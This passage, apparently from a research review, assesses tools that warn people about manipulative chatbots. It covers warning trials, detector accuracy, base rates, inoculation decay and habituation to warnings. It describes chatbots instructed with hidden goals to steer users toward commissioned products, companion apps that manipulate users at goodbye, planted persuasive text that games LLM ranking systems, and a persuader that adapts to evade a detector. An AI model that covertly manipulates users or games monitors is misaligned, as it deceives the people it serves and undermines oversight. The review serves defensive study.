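In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that also told people what to do. They asked 120 people to make four decisions with a chatbot's help: which candidate to hire, which fund to invest in, which business plan to pitch and how much access to their files to give a coding assistant. The chatbot had a hidden goal in two of the conversations, such as selling a fund that paid the broker a high fee, and was honest in the other two.

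Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI model that read the conversation and could send them private notes. Each note was two or three sentences long and recommended a specific action. Manipulative chatbots achieved their goal in 65.4% of conversations without the warden and 30.4% with it. The reduction was between 38 and 45 percentage points for three of the decisions, but for hiring it was 19 points and not statistically significant.

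The warden was a weaker model than the chatbot it monitored, which gives some hope that wardens could protect people from more advanced systems. But in honest conversations, it reduced the share of people who made the right choice by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, for example, it sometimes misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering.

Some of the notes nearly gave people the answer. In the investment task, one person received a note with advice to stick to their calculations, which favoured the better fund. The fall in the manipulator's success therefore reflects the warden's advice on the decision as well as its warnings about manipulation.

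Wachowiak and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a warning from the effect of its content in a simulation where language models played the human participants. The manipulator succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could send full notes than when it could send only a bare risk warning. That suggests the content matters, but the simulated participants followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did. How well a bare warning would have worked on people is unknown.

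A tool that gives advice can also be wrong or serve interests other than the user's. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a live monitor as a second layer of persuasion and argue that somebody independent should audit it. This concern applies even to an alert as simple as a barking dog, but more strongly to a tool that recommends a particular investment.

### Warnings during a scam call

If one well-timed warning provides most of the protection, a tool would not need to flag every reply. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared single and repeated alerts in an experiment on telephone fraud. They told 98 people that a caller might be genuine or a fraud, then played them a simulated call from a scammer posing as a prosecutor. One group got no alerts, another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial information, and a third saw, at each stage of the call, an AI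 model's prediction of what the caller would say next. A correct prediction gives the listener evidence that the caller is following a script.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the repeated predictions worked better, because the single-warning group was not significantly more suspicious than the group without alerts. But the single warning came in the fourth of five stages, so it could not have affected the first three. By the final stage, average suspicion was 5.63 with the single warning, 5.73 with the predictions and 4.43 without alerts. One warning at the right moment seems to have raised suspicion nearly as much as repeated predictions. The experiment measured only suspicion, and a suspicious person may still stay on the line.

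### Recognising manipulation and resisting it

The AI Watchdog results do not fit very well with the idea that flags work by helping people recognise manipulation and then resist it. Across all five groups, 80% of people never marked a manipulative reply. People who saw dismissible alerts complied less, but they marked hardly more replies than people without a tool.

Participants may have seen no point in marking a reply when the dog had already barked at it. That would explain why people who had to answer the dog marked almost nothing. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues also asked everyone afterwards to rate how present manipulative patterns had been, on a scale from 1 to 7. People who had seen dismissible alerts, about 13 on average that each named a pattern, did not report more manipulation than the group without a tool. Their average rating was 3.1, compared with 3.5, and the difference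 was not significant.

Perhaps many of them disagreed with the dog but paused long enough to compare the options. Someone who looks up both hotels can choose the better one without forming an opinion about why the chatbot praised the other. That protects them, but they learn little about the tactic and may be just as easy to steer without the dog.

People can also recognise manipulation without resisting it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment by Tobias Werner and colleagues in which people who noticed that an assistant was steering their purchases still often chose the promoted product. In the AI Watchdog trial, people who scored better on a test of spotting misinformation marked more manipulative replies, but they did not comply significantly less.

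People can sometimes notice a tactic and still reasonably take the advice. Participants in the AI Watchdog trial were most likely to mark replies in which the chatbot claimed human feelings or memories, yet they accepted 73.3% of the suggestions that followed. A Paris bakery may be worth visiting even if the chatbot recommending it falsely claims to remember the smell of its bread.

The DISARM trial suggests that flags during a conversation reduce a chatbot's influence more than a full explanation afterwards. Smith and colleagues told everyone about the chatbot's hidden aim after the conversation. Among people who had seen no flags, willingness to act on the advice then fell from 4.24 to 3.63 on a scale from 1 to 7. Among people who had seen flags, it was already 3.23 before the explanation. This may be because people look for reasons to keep advice they have already accepted.

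### How much weight the trials can bear

| Trial | People | Source of the alerts | Outcome | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 488 | The chatbot's own plan | Belief shift | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | 60 of 150 | A detector | Compliance | 71.7% | 53.7% (dismissible alerts) |
| Wachowiak and colleagues | 120 | A second AI model, with advice | Compliance | 65.4% | 30.4% |

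Live alerts reduced influence in all of these trials, but none of the trials replicates another. Each used a different tool, chatbot and set of tasks, so each estimate of the effect's size rests on a single experiment. The DISARM trial gives the most precise estimate, but it measured beliefs and intentions, and its flags were better than any real detector could provide. The other two trials measured choices and used software that had to generate its alerts from the conversation, but the choices were hypothetical. Participants in the AI Watchdog trial, for example, did not have to pay for the hotel or stay in it. People might check more carefully when their own money is at stake, with or without an alert.

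The percentages are also hard to compare. Some people would have chosen the promoted hotel or fund without any manipulation, so even a perfect tool would not reduce compliance to zero. The larger effect in the DISARM trial therefore does not show that its interface works better than a barking dog.

It is also unclear whether live flags protect people better than a simple warning in advance. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) gave some of their 2,144 American participants a short message saying that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. The message reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% without any detector. But ChatGPT was arguing against economic misconceptions that the participants held, so those who resisted were more likely to stay wrong. A live flag could in principle avoid this by not appearing when a chatbot gives good advice, but the warden's mistakes with honest chatbots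 show how difficult that is in practice.

These tools also faced easy opponents, because no persuader was trained or instructed to evade them. DISARM's chatbot wrote down its tactics for the interface to read, and AI Watchdog's chatbot manipulated people on a fixed schedule. The manipulative chatbots in the warden trial could respond when people objected, but they could not see the warden's notes, and their instructions did not mention the warden. The scam caller followed a script, but Kim and colleagues point out that a real scammer could respond to a "fake prosecutor" alert by producing forged court documents.

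## How accurately can software detect manipulation?

Software detects manipulation fairly well when the manipulation follows a narrow pattern with visible signs in the text. A leading detector labels about four in five ordinary conversations between people correctly, but it flags nearly a quarter of the honest ones. Where manipulation is rare, even a better detector would raise more false flags than correct ones. Researchers have measured these rates almost entirely on persuaders who weren't trying to avoid detection, so a tool in everyday use may do worse.

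### Why people disagree about the label

A detector has only the words to go on, and the same words can be harmless or manipulative depending on why somebody chose them. "I know your manager" can be small talk at a party or a threat from an angry customer. Dartmouth researchers put it on a list of 175 phrases common in manipulative conversations and used the list to search film scripts, according to the college's *Can Large Language Models Identify Manipulative Language?* A match only suggested where to look. Similarly, a chatbot's claim that "most travellers prefer Hotel A" is helpful if it is true and the chatbot has no stake in the booking, but manipulative if its purpose is to earn a hidden commission.

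Pressure can also build slowly. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* that single remarks often look harmless and that the speaker's intention becomes clear only over the whole dialogue. AI Watchdog's detector judges one exchange at a time, so it could miss manipulation that builds this way.

People also have difficulty recognizing manipulation, which makes detectors hard to test. Researchers usually score a detector against labels assigned by people. If two careful people often disagree about whether a reply is manipulative, no detector can match both people's labels.

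Simple percentages can hide the disagreement. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), annotators checked persuasion labels that an AI model had put on conversations between AI agents. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 75% of the labels. But they accepted most labels, and two people who usually say yes will often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

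A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are commonly called moderate, and those from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. The persuasion labels had a kappa of only 0.19, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 69% agreement.

Smith and colleagues had this problem when they tried to build a detector for DISARM. Two of them independently labelled 100 chatbot replies, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.352 to 0.486. A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs (0.010 to 0.106). A better model might have agreed with them more, but it could not have matched both people closely.

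Poonsiriwong and colleagues had much less trouble. Two of them labelled 150 of their chatbot's replies without knowing which ones contained planned manipulation. Their kappa was 0.78 with each other, and each scored 0.88 against the script. The definitions probably helped, since most describe something a reader can point to, such as a chatbot's claim to have memories. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI models, supports this explanation. Its annotators judged whether a reply broke one specific rule and reached a kappa of 0.76 with each other. An AI judge reached 0.71 with them.

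A high kappa means that people apply a definition consistently, but a narrow definition may still miss many ways to manipulate someone, such as presenting a slanted choice of facts.

### AI Watchdog's detector

Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose their detector by testing nine freely downloadable language models on 90 replies each. Three caught every planned manipulation but flagged most of the honest replies. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified about 92% of the replies correctly. It caught 28 of the 30 planned manipulations and wrongly flagged five of the other 60 replies.

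It did worse in the experiment itself. Measured against the script, its true-positive rate was about 87% and its false-positive rate was about 25%, three times the false-positive rate in the earlier test.

The script doesn't perfectly identify which replies were manipulative, because the chatbot sometimes failed to manipulate when instructed to and sometimes manipulated without instructions. But each human coder found manipulation in only 2% of the replies meant to be neutral, so most of the flags on those replies were probably mistakes.

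The test also made detection easier than it would be outside the laboratory. The chatbot's instructions for favouring one hotel closely matched the detector's definition of brand bias, and both described giving the other hotel a single sentence. Few real manipulators would match a detector's definition so closely.

### Progress since 2024

Much of the earlier research used conversations between people. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) collected 4,000 film dialogues and had three people label each one for manipulation. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.596 on a version of kappa for more than two annotators. On the dialogues where all three agreed, GPT-4 Turbo labelled 65.7% correctly without being given examples. An older open model, Llama 2 13B, reached 76.8% after training on the dataset.

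About 69% of the dialogues were manipulative, so a program that flagged every dialogue would have scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo. The models tended to mistake swearing and other hostile language for manipulation.

Gao and colleagues later tested newer models on the same dataset. GPT-5 Chat scored 72.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74.6%. A much smaller model that the team trained for the task scored 78.6%, less than two points above the best result of 2024. GPT-5 Chat's results imply that it flagged about 80% of the honest dialogues, and even the specially trained model flagged 47% of them. Stronger general models released since then may do better.

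Films exaggerate, so Gao and colleagues also built a dataset from unscripted conversations in web videos. Their best detector labelled 81.2% of these correctly, with a true-positive rate of 83% and a false-positive rate of 23%. On a set of courtroom dialogues, their best score was 91.3%. The web-video test included only dialogues on which all three annotators had agreed, which left out about a third of the collection. Human disagreement can't explain the detector's errors, then, and accuracy would probably be lower on the disputed dialogues.

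Some tactics are much easier to detect than others. *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) tested several language models, now rather old, on 23 persuasion techniques. The models did well on appeals to authority and fear, which tend to use recognisable wording. Several models scored below 0.20 on red herrings, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false flags. A red herring distracts from the point at issue, so a detector has to work out what that point is to spot one.

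A live tool also has to decide before the conversation ends. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tests this with 240 scam conversations and 60 legitimate ones. Four of the models had the following results.

| Model | Stepped in during a scam | Stepped in during a legitimate conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0% |

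GPT-4.1-mini would be the better tool for most people, although GPT-4o caught slightly more scams. Llama intervened more often when nothing was wrong than when there was a scam. These are older models too, but the differences between them show how much a tool's usefulness depends on the model it uses.

False-positive rates also depend on which honest conversations the researchers choose to test. Small talk is an easy test because it looks nothing like a scam. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) includes a harder one, with 76 harmless conversations that begin as a scam might, for example with a relative asking for money. The detector wrongly flagged five of them, or 6.6%. With so few conversations, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 15%.

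### When the type of text changes

A detector that works well on one kind of text may work poorly on another. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, found that a tool for protecting AI ranking systems, rather than human readers, did much worse on some kinds of text than on others. Some shopping and search services use a language model to rank product listings or web pages. Sellers can exploit this by adding text that argues for their own product. In one test, a made-up story about trying several brands moved a car-engine hose from tenth place to first.

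SCI-Defense uses a language model to score each text on five persuasion devices, including piled-up endorsements and attacks on named competitors. If the score is too high, the tool moves the text to the bottom of the ranking. Yu and colleagues tested it on two kinds of attack. One added a chain of reasoning that ended by recommending the product or page, and the other added invented first-person reviews.

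| Type of text | Reasoning attacks detected | Review attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon product listings | 97.5% | 100% |
| Web pages | 50.0% | 77.1% |

The tool missed more attacks on web pages because an argument for an informative page sounds less like a sales pitch. This happened even though Yu and colleagues had included some web pages when they set the threshold for a flag. They tested only 96 web attacks of each kind, but the drop in detection is too large to be due to chance.

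SCI-Defense also missed some attacks on product listings. One kind listed every conceivable buyer and use for a product, without any of the five devices. SCI-Defense caught about 1% of these, and they improved the product's rank in 17.5% of cases.

Its false-positive rate of 1.2% is far lower than AI Watchdog's, but a tool for chatbot users probably couldn't match it. Honest product listings mostly state facts and rarely argue, so an argument stands out, whereas honest chatbots routinely recommend things and give reasons. Chatbots also cover a wide range of subjects, and the same person may ask one about a hotel, a rash and an election on the same day.

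### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose someone receives 1,000 chatbot replies, of which 50 are manipulative. A detector checks them all, and it flags 80% of manipulative replies and 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative replies | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest replies | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All replies | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, or about 30%. The detector is much more likely to flag a manipulative reply than an honest one, but there are 19 times as many honest replies for it to get wrong. In general, if *b* is the share of replies that are manipulative (the *base rate*), then:

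share of flags that are right = (*b* × true-positive rate) ÷ (*b* × true-positive rate + (1 − *b*) × false-positive rate)

Wang and colleagues saw the same thing while building their dataset. They ran GPT-4 over a large collection of film dialogues, where manipulation is fairly rare, and checked 1,378 dialogues that it had flagged. Only 464, or 34%, were manipulative.

Trials of flagging tools can hide how often flags would be wrong where manipulation is rare, because the trials contain so much of it. In the AI Watchdog experiment, 10 of every 28 replies contained planned manipulation, and about 66% of the detector's flags were on those replies. If only 5% of replies were manipulative and the error rates stayed the same, about 16% of its flags would be right.

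The base rate in ordinary use is unknown, and it must vary widely between products. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude and found that fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. This figure does not measure manipulation and leaves out milder cases, but it suggests that serious problems are rare in a general-purpose chatbot. At a base rate of one in 1,000, fewer than 1% of the example detector's flags would be correct.

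Manipulation can be much more common in companion apps. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports that in five such apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to a user's goodbye were emotionally manipulative, while in a sixth, none were. At a base rate of 37.4%, about 83% of the example detector's flags would be right. A detector may therefore be worth running on a companion app even if it would be a nuisance on a general assistant.

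A tool that runs all day would produce many false flags. With the example detector and a base rate of 5%, somebody who reads 200 replies a day would see 27 flags, 19 of them false. A flagged reply would still be about six times as likely to be manipulative as the average reply. That justifies a notice suggesting that the person check the reply, but not one that accuses the chatbot of manipulation.

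The designer could set a stricter threshold. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate in the example would have to fall from 10% to about 4% without any loss of true positives. In practice, some loss is likely. When Yu and colleagues set a stricter threshold that cut false positives from 2.5% to 1.2%, detection of reasoning attacks fell from 95.8% to 89.6%.

Another option is to wait for several suspect replies before warning anyone. If the detector's errors were independent, an honest conversation of ten replies would have a 65% chance of at least one false flag but only a 7% chance of three or more. Real errors probably aren't independent, since a detector that misclassifies a chatbot's friendly style as flattery will tend to do so in every reply. The traveller may also have booked the hotel before the third suspect reply triggers a warning.

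## How long does the protection last?

A lesson about manipulation can wear off within two days or last for a month, depending largely on whether people remember it. Live flags rely less on memory, but people may stop noticing them. Nobody has measured how quickly that happens with chatbots. The 2026 trials of chatbot warnings and flags described so far measured protection only within a single session.

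The closest long-run evidence comes from studies of inoculation, computer security warnings and phishing training. The persuaders in these studies did not adapt to the training or warnings, so the results show how fast protection fades when the manipulation stays the same.

### How inoculation works

The social psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. He thought that people are bad at defending beliefs they have never heard anyone question, such as the belief that they should brush their teeth after every meal. A mild attack on the belief might prepare them for a stronger one, much as a vaccine prepares the body for an infection.

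An inoculation first creates a sense of threat by telling people that somebody may attack their belief, which is meant to motivate them to defend it. They then meet a weakened attack, such as a brief claim that brushing damages tooth enamel. Finally, they practise refuting it by reading a rebuttal or writing their own. A forewarning provides only the threat and leaves people to find their own counterarguments.

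In 2010, John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled earlier inoculation experiments and found that inoculated people resisted a later attack better than people who had received no preparation, by about 0.43 standard deviations. Wood and Quinn found a slightly smaller effect, 0.38, for forewarning, but the two figures come from different experiments, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the extra practice adds.

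Banas and Rains found that protection was about as strong after a moderate delay as it was immediately after the lesson, and that it declined after about two weeks. Some researchers had expected resistance to grow for a while first, as people kept thinking of new arguments. Inoculations that made people feel more threatened also did not produce significantly more resistance, which does not fit well with the theory that resistance begins with feeling threatened.

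### From single arguments to general tactics

McGuire's method requires knowing which belief will be attacked and roughly what the attacker will say. That is impractical when the attacker is a chatbot that can argue about anything. Many researchers now teach people to recognise tactics that recur across subjects.

In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested five videos, each about a minute and a half long and covering one tactic. The tactics were emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false choices between two options, scapegoating and personal attacks. The videos warned viewers about the tactic, explained what was wrong with it and showed harmless examples, including one from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

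All five videos made people better at distinguishing posts that used the tactic from neutral posts on the same subject, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. The effect on what people said they would share was smaller. The video on false choices, for example, improved recognition by 0.68 but the quality of sharing decisions by only 0.22. Most studies of how long inoculation lasts measure recognition or judgments of posts, so they probably overstate how long it changes people's behaviour.

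### How quickly people lose the benefit

The most thorough study of this question is *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025), which reports five experiments with 11,759 Americans. It compares three lesson formats and tests whether a second lesson, or booster, given about ten days later restores the protection.

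The first experiment used a written message about climate change. Participants later read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming, and then estimated what percentage of climate scientists believe humans cause it. Separate groups took this test immediately, about 8 days later or about 29 days later, so that an earlier test could not refresh anyone's memory.

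The second experiment used *Bad News*, an online game in which players spread fake news and learn six common tactics. The other three used a video about emotional language. In the last of these, everyone rated one set of social media posts immediately after the video and another set 29 days later.

The table gives the advantage of inoculated people over a control group in standard deviations.

| Format | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days with a booster |
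|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written message | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video followed by a test | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

The written message lost about half its effect in the first 8 days, but only another seventh of the original effect over the next three weeks. This resembles a forgetting curve, which is steep at first and then flattens. The game's effect faded faster, but that experiment had only about 135 people in each group, too few to tell a small remaining effect from none.

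The written message's protection may look more durable than it was. The message contained both a warning about false petitions and information about the scientific consensus, which people then had to estimate in the test. People who read the message and then saw the petition gave higher estimates than they had before reading either (92.1%, up from 84.7%). They had evidently learned about the consensus, and some of the effect that lasted a month may have been memory of that information rather than resistance to manipulation.

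Maertens and colleagues conclude that videos can work for a month, but they report that without a booster the effect lost significance within two weeks. The results probably differ because everyone in the last experiment took a test straight after watching. Rating the ten posts in that test let people practise what they had just learned.

Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, examined the effect of testing people immediately after an intervention. They showed people an inoculation video and tested only some of them right away. After 48 hours, those who had taken the immediate test were still 0.42 standard deviations better than a control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones. The others were only 0.01 standard deviations better. A second experiment, which used a game, produced very similar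 results.

Most people who see an educational advert or click through a browser extension's welcome screen won't take a test afterwards, so two days is a better estimate for them than a month. Adding a few practice questions would be easy, but users might skip them.

### Forgetting or losing interest

People could lose their resistance because they forget the lesson or because they stop caring about manipulation. To find out which matters more, Maertens and colleagues gave participants a quiz on the lesson and asked how motivated they felt to resist misinformation.

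The results mostly suggest that the protection fades because people forget. After 29 days, people who had read the climate message twice remembered it much better than those who had read it once, by 0.74 standard deviations, but were no more motivated. A second, five-minute version of the game also improved memory without increasing motivation. In statistical models, memory predicted resistance more strongly than motivation did. Motivation seemed to help partly because motivated people remembered more.

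For the video, Maertens and colleagues designed boosters to separate the two explanations. A "threat" booster used emotional music and warned people about manipulation but didn't explain how it works. A "memory" booster repeated the video's explanation without the music or warning. A third group watched the original video again.

| Second video | Advantage over the control group after 29 days |
|---|---|
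| Unrelated video | 0.23 |
| Original video again | 0.25 |
| Threat booster | 0.26 |
| Memory booster | 0.44 |

The memory booster worked best, and people who saw it ended up with a larger advantage than the video had produced on the first day. The threat booster added almost nothing, but it failed to make people more motivated, so the experiment can't show whether greater motivation would have helped.

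Memory doesn't explain everything either, because watching the original video again improved people's quiz scores at least as much as the memory booster did but barely improved their ability to spot manipulative posts. Perhaps a fresh explanation helps people apply an idea more than rewatching the video does. The boosters' benefits are also less certain than the table suggests. After 29 days, people who had read the written message and then had a booster did not resist the petition significantly better than people who had only read the message once.

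All these figures come from people who kept returning to a paid survey. In the last video experiment, 60% of participants dropped out or missed a deadline. Those who remained may have been more conscientious than most people and better at remembering what they had seen.

### Videos on real platforms

Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran two of their videos as adverts on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within 24 hours, some viewers and a matched group who had not seen the advert were shown one question, which asked what manipulative tactic a headline used. Across 22,632 answers, viewers were right slightly more often. The difference was equivalent to 4 or 5 percentage points on a question that half of people get right, just below the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

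A smaller Instagram campaign seems much more encouraging. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, targeted 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. The treatment was a 19-second advert about emotional manipulation, with a fake headline linking yoga to cancer as an example. Between one and ten days later, 59.6% of people who had seen it recognised the manipulation in a new headline, compared with 38.2% of a control group. Five months later the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%, so the gap was still about 22 points.

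A 19-second video showed no loss of effect after five months, which is surprising because longer lessons faded within weeks. The result may reflect how the researchers selected people rather than lasting protection. Instagram did not allow full randomisation, and people in the treatment group could answer only if they had watched at least half of the advert. About 0.9% of the treatment group answered the first question, compared with 0.2% of the control group.

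The treatment group may therefore have contained more people who were already interested in manipulation. That difference would not fade, because it would not depend on remembering the video. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a lesson on one tactic may be easier to remember. This is plausible, but the study's design can't separate the two explanations. They also asked only one question, with two possible answers, and couldn't tell whether the same people answered both times.

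Neither campaign measured what people did when they encountered manipulation. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this on Twitter, now X, in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*. They ran adverts aimed at users who followed accounts that had posted misinformation, then tracked what those users posted. In the first of two studies, 0.47% of posts with links included one to an unreliable site, in both the treatment group and the control group.

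This is weak evidence that the video failed, because only about 7.5% of the targeted users may have seen it. But the data give reason for caution about claims of lasting effects, because researchers could find statistically significant changes in opposite directions depending on whether they compared the hours or the days around the campaign. If they chose the time period after seeing the data, they could report either result.

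### Warnings that people stop noticing

A live flag avoids the problem of forgetting, since it appears each time the detector finds something suspicious. But repetition leads to *habituation*, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it. For example, most computer users have dismissed a cookie notice without reading it.

To study habituation, Anthony Vance and colleagues measured people's brain activity and eye movements as they saw the same security warnings over five working days (*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, 2018). Attention declined with repetition and recovered only partly between days. The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment, in which people became less likely to heed warnings about the permissions that phone apps requested. In both experiments, changing the appearance of the warnings slowed the decline.

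In their review of earlier research, Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe other ways to keep warnings effective. One is to wait for a natural pause, since people disregard a message much less then than when it interrupts another task. Another is to briefly block a risky action and draw attention to the important information, which in one study made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. Blocking isn't reliably better, though, since requiring people to write answers in AI Watchdog brought no clear gain.

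Attention to chatbot flags would probably change over time much as attention to security warnings does, because both interrupt people who are trying to do something else. Attention to flags may fall even faster, since they can appear far more often. People in the AI Watchdog trial saw about 13 alerts in a 30-to-40-minute session, more than many people see from their browser in a month.

Many security warnings repeat the same text, whereas AI Watchdog writes a new question about each suspect reply. That variety might slow habituation, although every alert uses the same dog and bark. The trial can't show whether it does, because everyone planned the Paris trip first and the presentation second. If people responded less to later alerts, the change of task could be the reason.

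Apart from habituation, people can also stop responding because they have learned that a tool is often wrong. This is partly sensible. If 19 of a person's 27 daily flags are false, as in the earlier example, ignoring most of them saves time but leaves the person somewhat less safe. A more accurate detector would reduce this kind of neglect. It would help less with habituation, which can develop even when every warning is correct, though fewer false flags would mean less repetition.

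### Phishing training in a hospital system

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful links. Many employers send their staff imitation phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. This training resembles the demonstration in Sagarin and Cialdini's experiment, where students resisted misleading adverts better after learning that one had fooled them.

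Grant Ho and colleagues tested phishing training in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Over eight months, they sent ten imitation phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. They randomly assigned employees to receive different kinds of training or none. Trained employees failed the tests only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Employees who had recently completed the organisation's annual security course did not do significantly better than others.

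Most people spent very little time on the lesson that appeared after they clicked. Employees can close the page, while people in an experiment usually have to sit through the lesson. That helps explain why a method that works on students in a laboratory did so little for hospital staff in the middle of a shift.

These results apply most directly to briefings, videos and explanations that appear after a mistake. They are probably a better guide to everyday use than the inoculation experiments, because Ho and colleagues measured what people did over months, when nobody had asked them to look for manipulation. The results apply much less to live flags, because hospital employees who opened an imitation email had to remember the training unaided, whereas a flag would have appeared beside the email.

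A phishing email also asks for one quick action, which the recipient should nearly always refuse. Someone talking to a chatbot has more time to notice a problem but can't refuse everything it suggests. The results therefore suggest that users will skip explanations, but they aren't good evidence that a flag would reduce harm by only 1.7 points.

### What one session can show

No chatbot trial discussed so far tested a flagging tool over weeks of ordinary use. Smith and colleagues measured beliefs soon after a conversation with DISARM, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did the same after their intent disclosure. These designs can't show whether a person would still read the notice in the twentieth conversation, or whether someone who had used a tool for a month would resist manipulation better once it was gone.

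How long protection needs to last depends on the harm. A traveller who books the worse hotel has lost money even if the chatbot's influence fades the next day, so a flag that works for five minutes can be enough. Lasting effects matter more for political opinions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's effect had faded to 1.9 points after several months without any protection. If a warning had halved the initial shift, and the effect had then faded at the same rate in both cases, the warned and unwarned groups would have differed by only about 1 point by the end.

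Political warnings can still be useful, because people may vote or donate before the effect of persuasion fades, and a chatbot they use every day could renew it. But because persuasion normally fades, a follow-up study needs to include people who never saw a warning. Otherwise researchers could mistake that fading for lasting protection.

A general warning shown only when someone installs an app is easy to forget, but showing it at the start of every conversation makes it easy to ignore. The evidence on boosters and habituation suggests using an occasional reminder with new examples, but nobody has tested how often it should appear.

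### New topics and new tactics

Inoculation seems to carry over to new arguments and topics. If it didn't, it would be of little use even to people who remembered the lesson perfectly. Banas and Rains found that people resisted arguments the lesson had not mentioned about as well as those it had refuted. The videos in Roozenbeek and colleagues' experiments used fictional, non-political examples, yet viewers recognised the same tactics in posts adapted from real social media.

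Protection carries over less easily to a different tactic. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) taught people about emotional language and manipulation, then showed them a simulated feed (*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*). The lesson reduced engagement with emotional posts only when every post in the feed was invented and relevant to that tactic. When the researchers added real posts, or invented ones that used other tactics such as personal attacks, the effect seemed to disappear.

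The lesson therefore failed to protect people even against the tactic it covered when that tactic appeared among other content. People may recognise emotional manipulation when a researcher asks them to look for it but not think of it while scrolling. The same problem arises in a conversation with a chatbot, since most replies are useful and nothing prompts the person to check for a particular tactic.

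Another experiment had a better result. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (2023), McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues showed 2,430 people in Britain real misinformation on a simulated social media platform. Inoculation reduced engagement with it more than labels marking posts as false did. The two studies measured somewhat different things. Emotional posts can be honest, so people have less reason to avoid them than to avoid misinformation. Neither study tested conversations. The AI Watchdog trial did, but its briefings did not significantly reduce compliance, even though people had read them only minutes before.

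The difficulty with new tactics matters more if the persuader can adapt. The makers of a shopping chatbot could watch the same public videos as their customers and learn that the videos warn about fear and false choices. The chatbot could then recommend the promoted product calmly, offer four options and leave out the cheapest one. Even customers who remembered the videos perfectly would find none of those tactics in the reply.

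## Do warnings make people distrust honest messages too?

Warnings can make people distrust honest messages, but the effect is usually small, and teaching people about specific tactics seems mostly to avoid it. Most of this evidence is about news headlines. The limited evidence on chatbots suggests that a tool can protect people from a manipulative chatbot but also make them miss some good advice from an honest one.

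Warnings can do harm in other ways. Suppose the traveller planning a week in Paris has a tool that flags suspect replies. With general distrust, the traveller starts to doubt every recommendation, including the fair ones. With *backfire*, flagging a claim in favour of Hotel A makes the traveller believe it more and become keener on the hotel. With *false reassurance*, the traveller relaxes when no flag appears and accepts a slanted reply that the detector missed. A designer may not be able to fix all of these at once. Raising fewer flags might limit general distrust, but it would leave more manipulative replies unflagged.

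### Better judgment or more suspicion

People rate fake news as less reliable after playing an inoculation game such as *Bad News*. They may have become better at recognising fake news, or they may have become more suspicious of news in general. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, to try to distinguish between these explanations.

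They used signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators in the Second World War. An operator can catch more enemy planes by learning to recognise them, or by reporting every faint blip and accepting more false alarms. Readers face the same choice with headlines. Each headline seems more or less true to them, and they accept those that pass some threshold. A common measure of how well they tell true from false, wherever they set the threshold, is *d′* ("d-prime"):

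d′ = z(share of true headlines accepted) − z(share of false headlines accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. An invented example shows why this matters.

| | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted | Gap | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a lesson | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 1.1 |
| After a lesson | 70% | 28% | 42 points | 1.1 |

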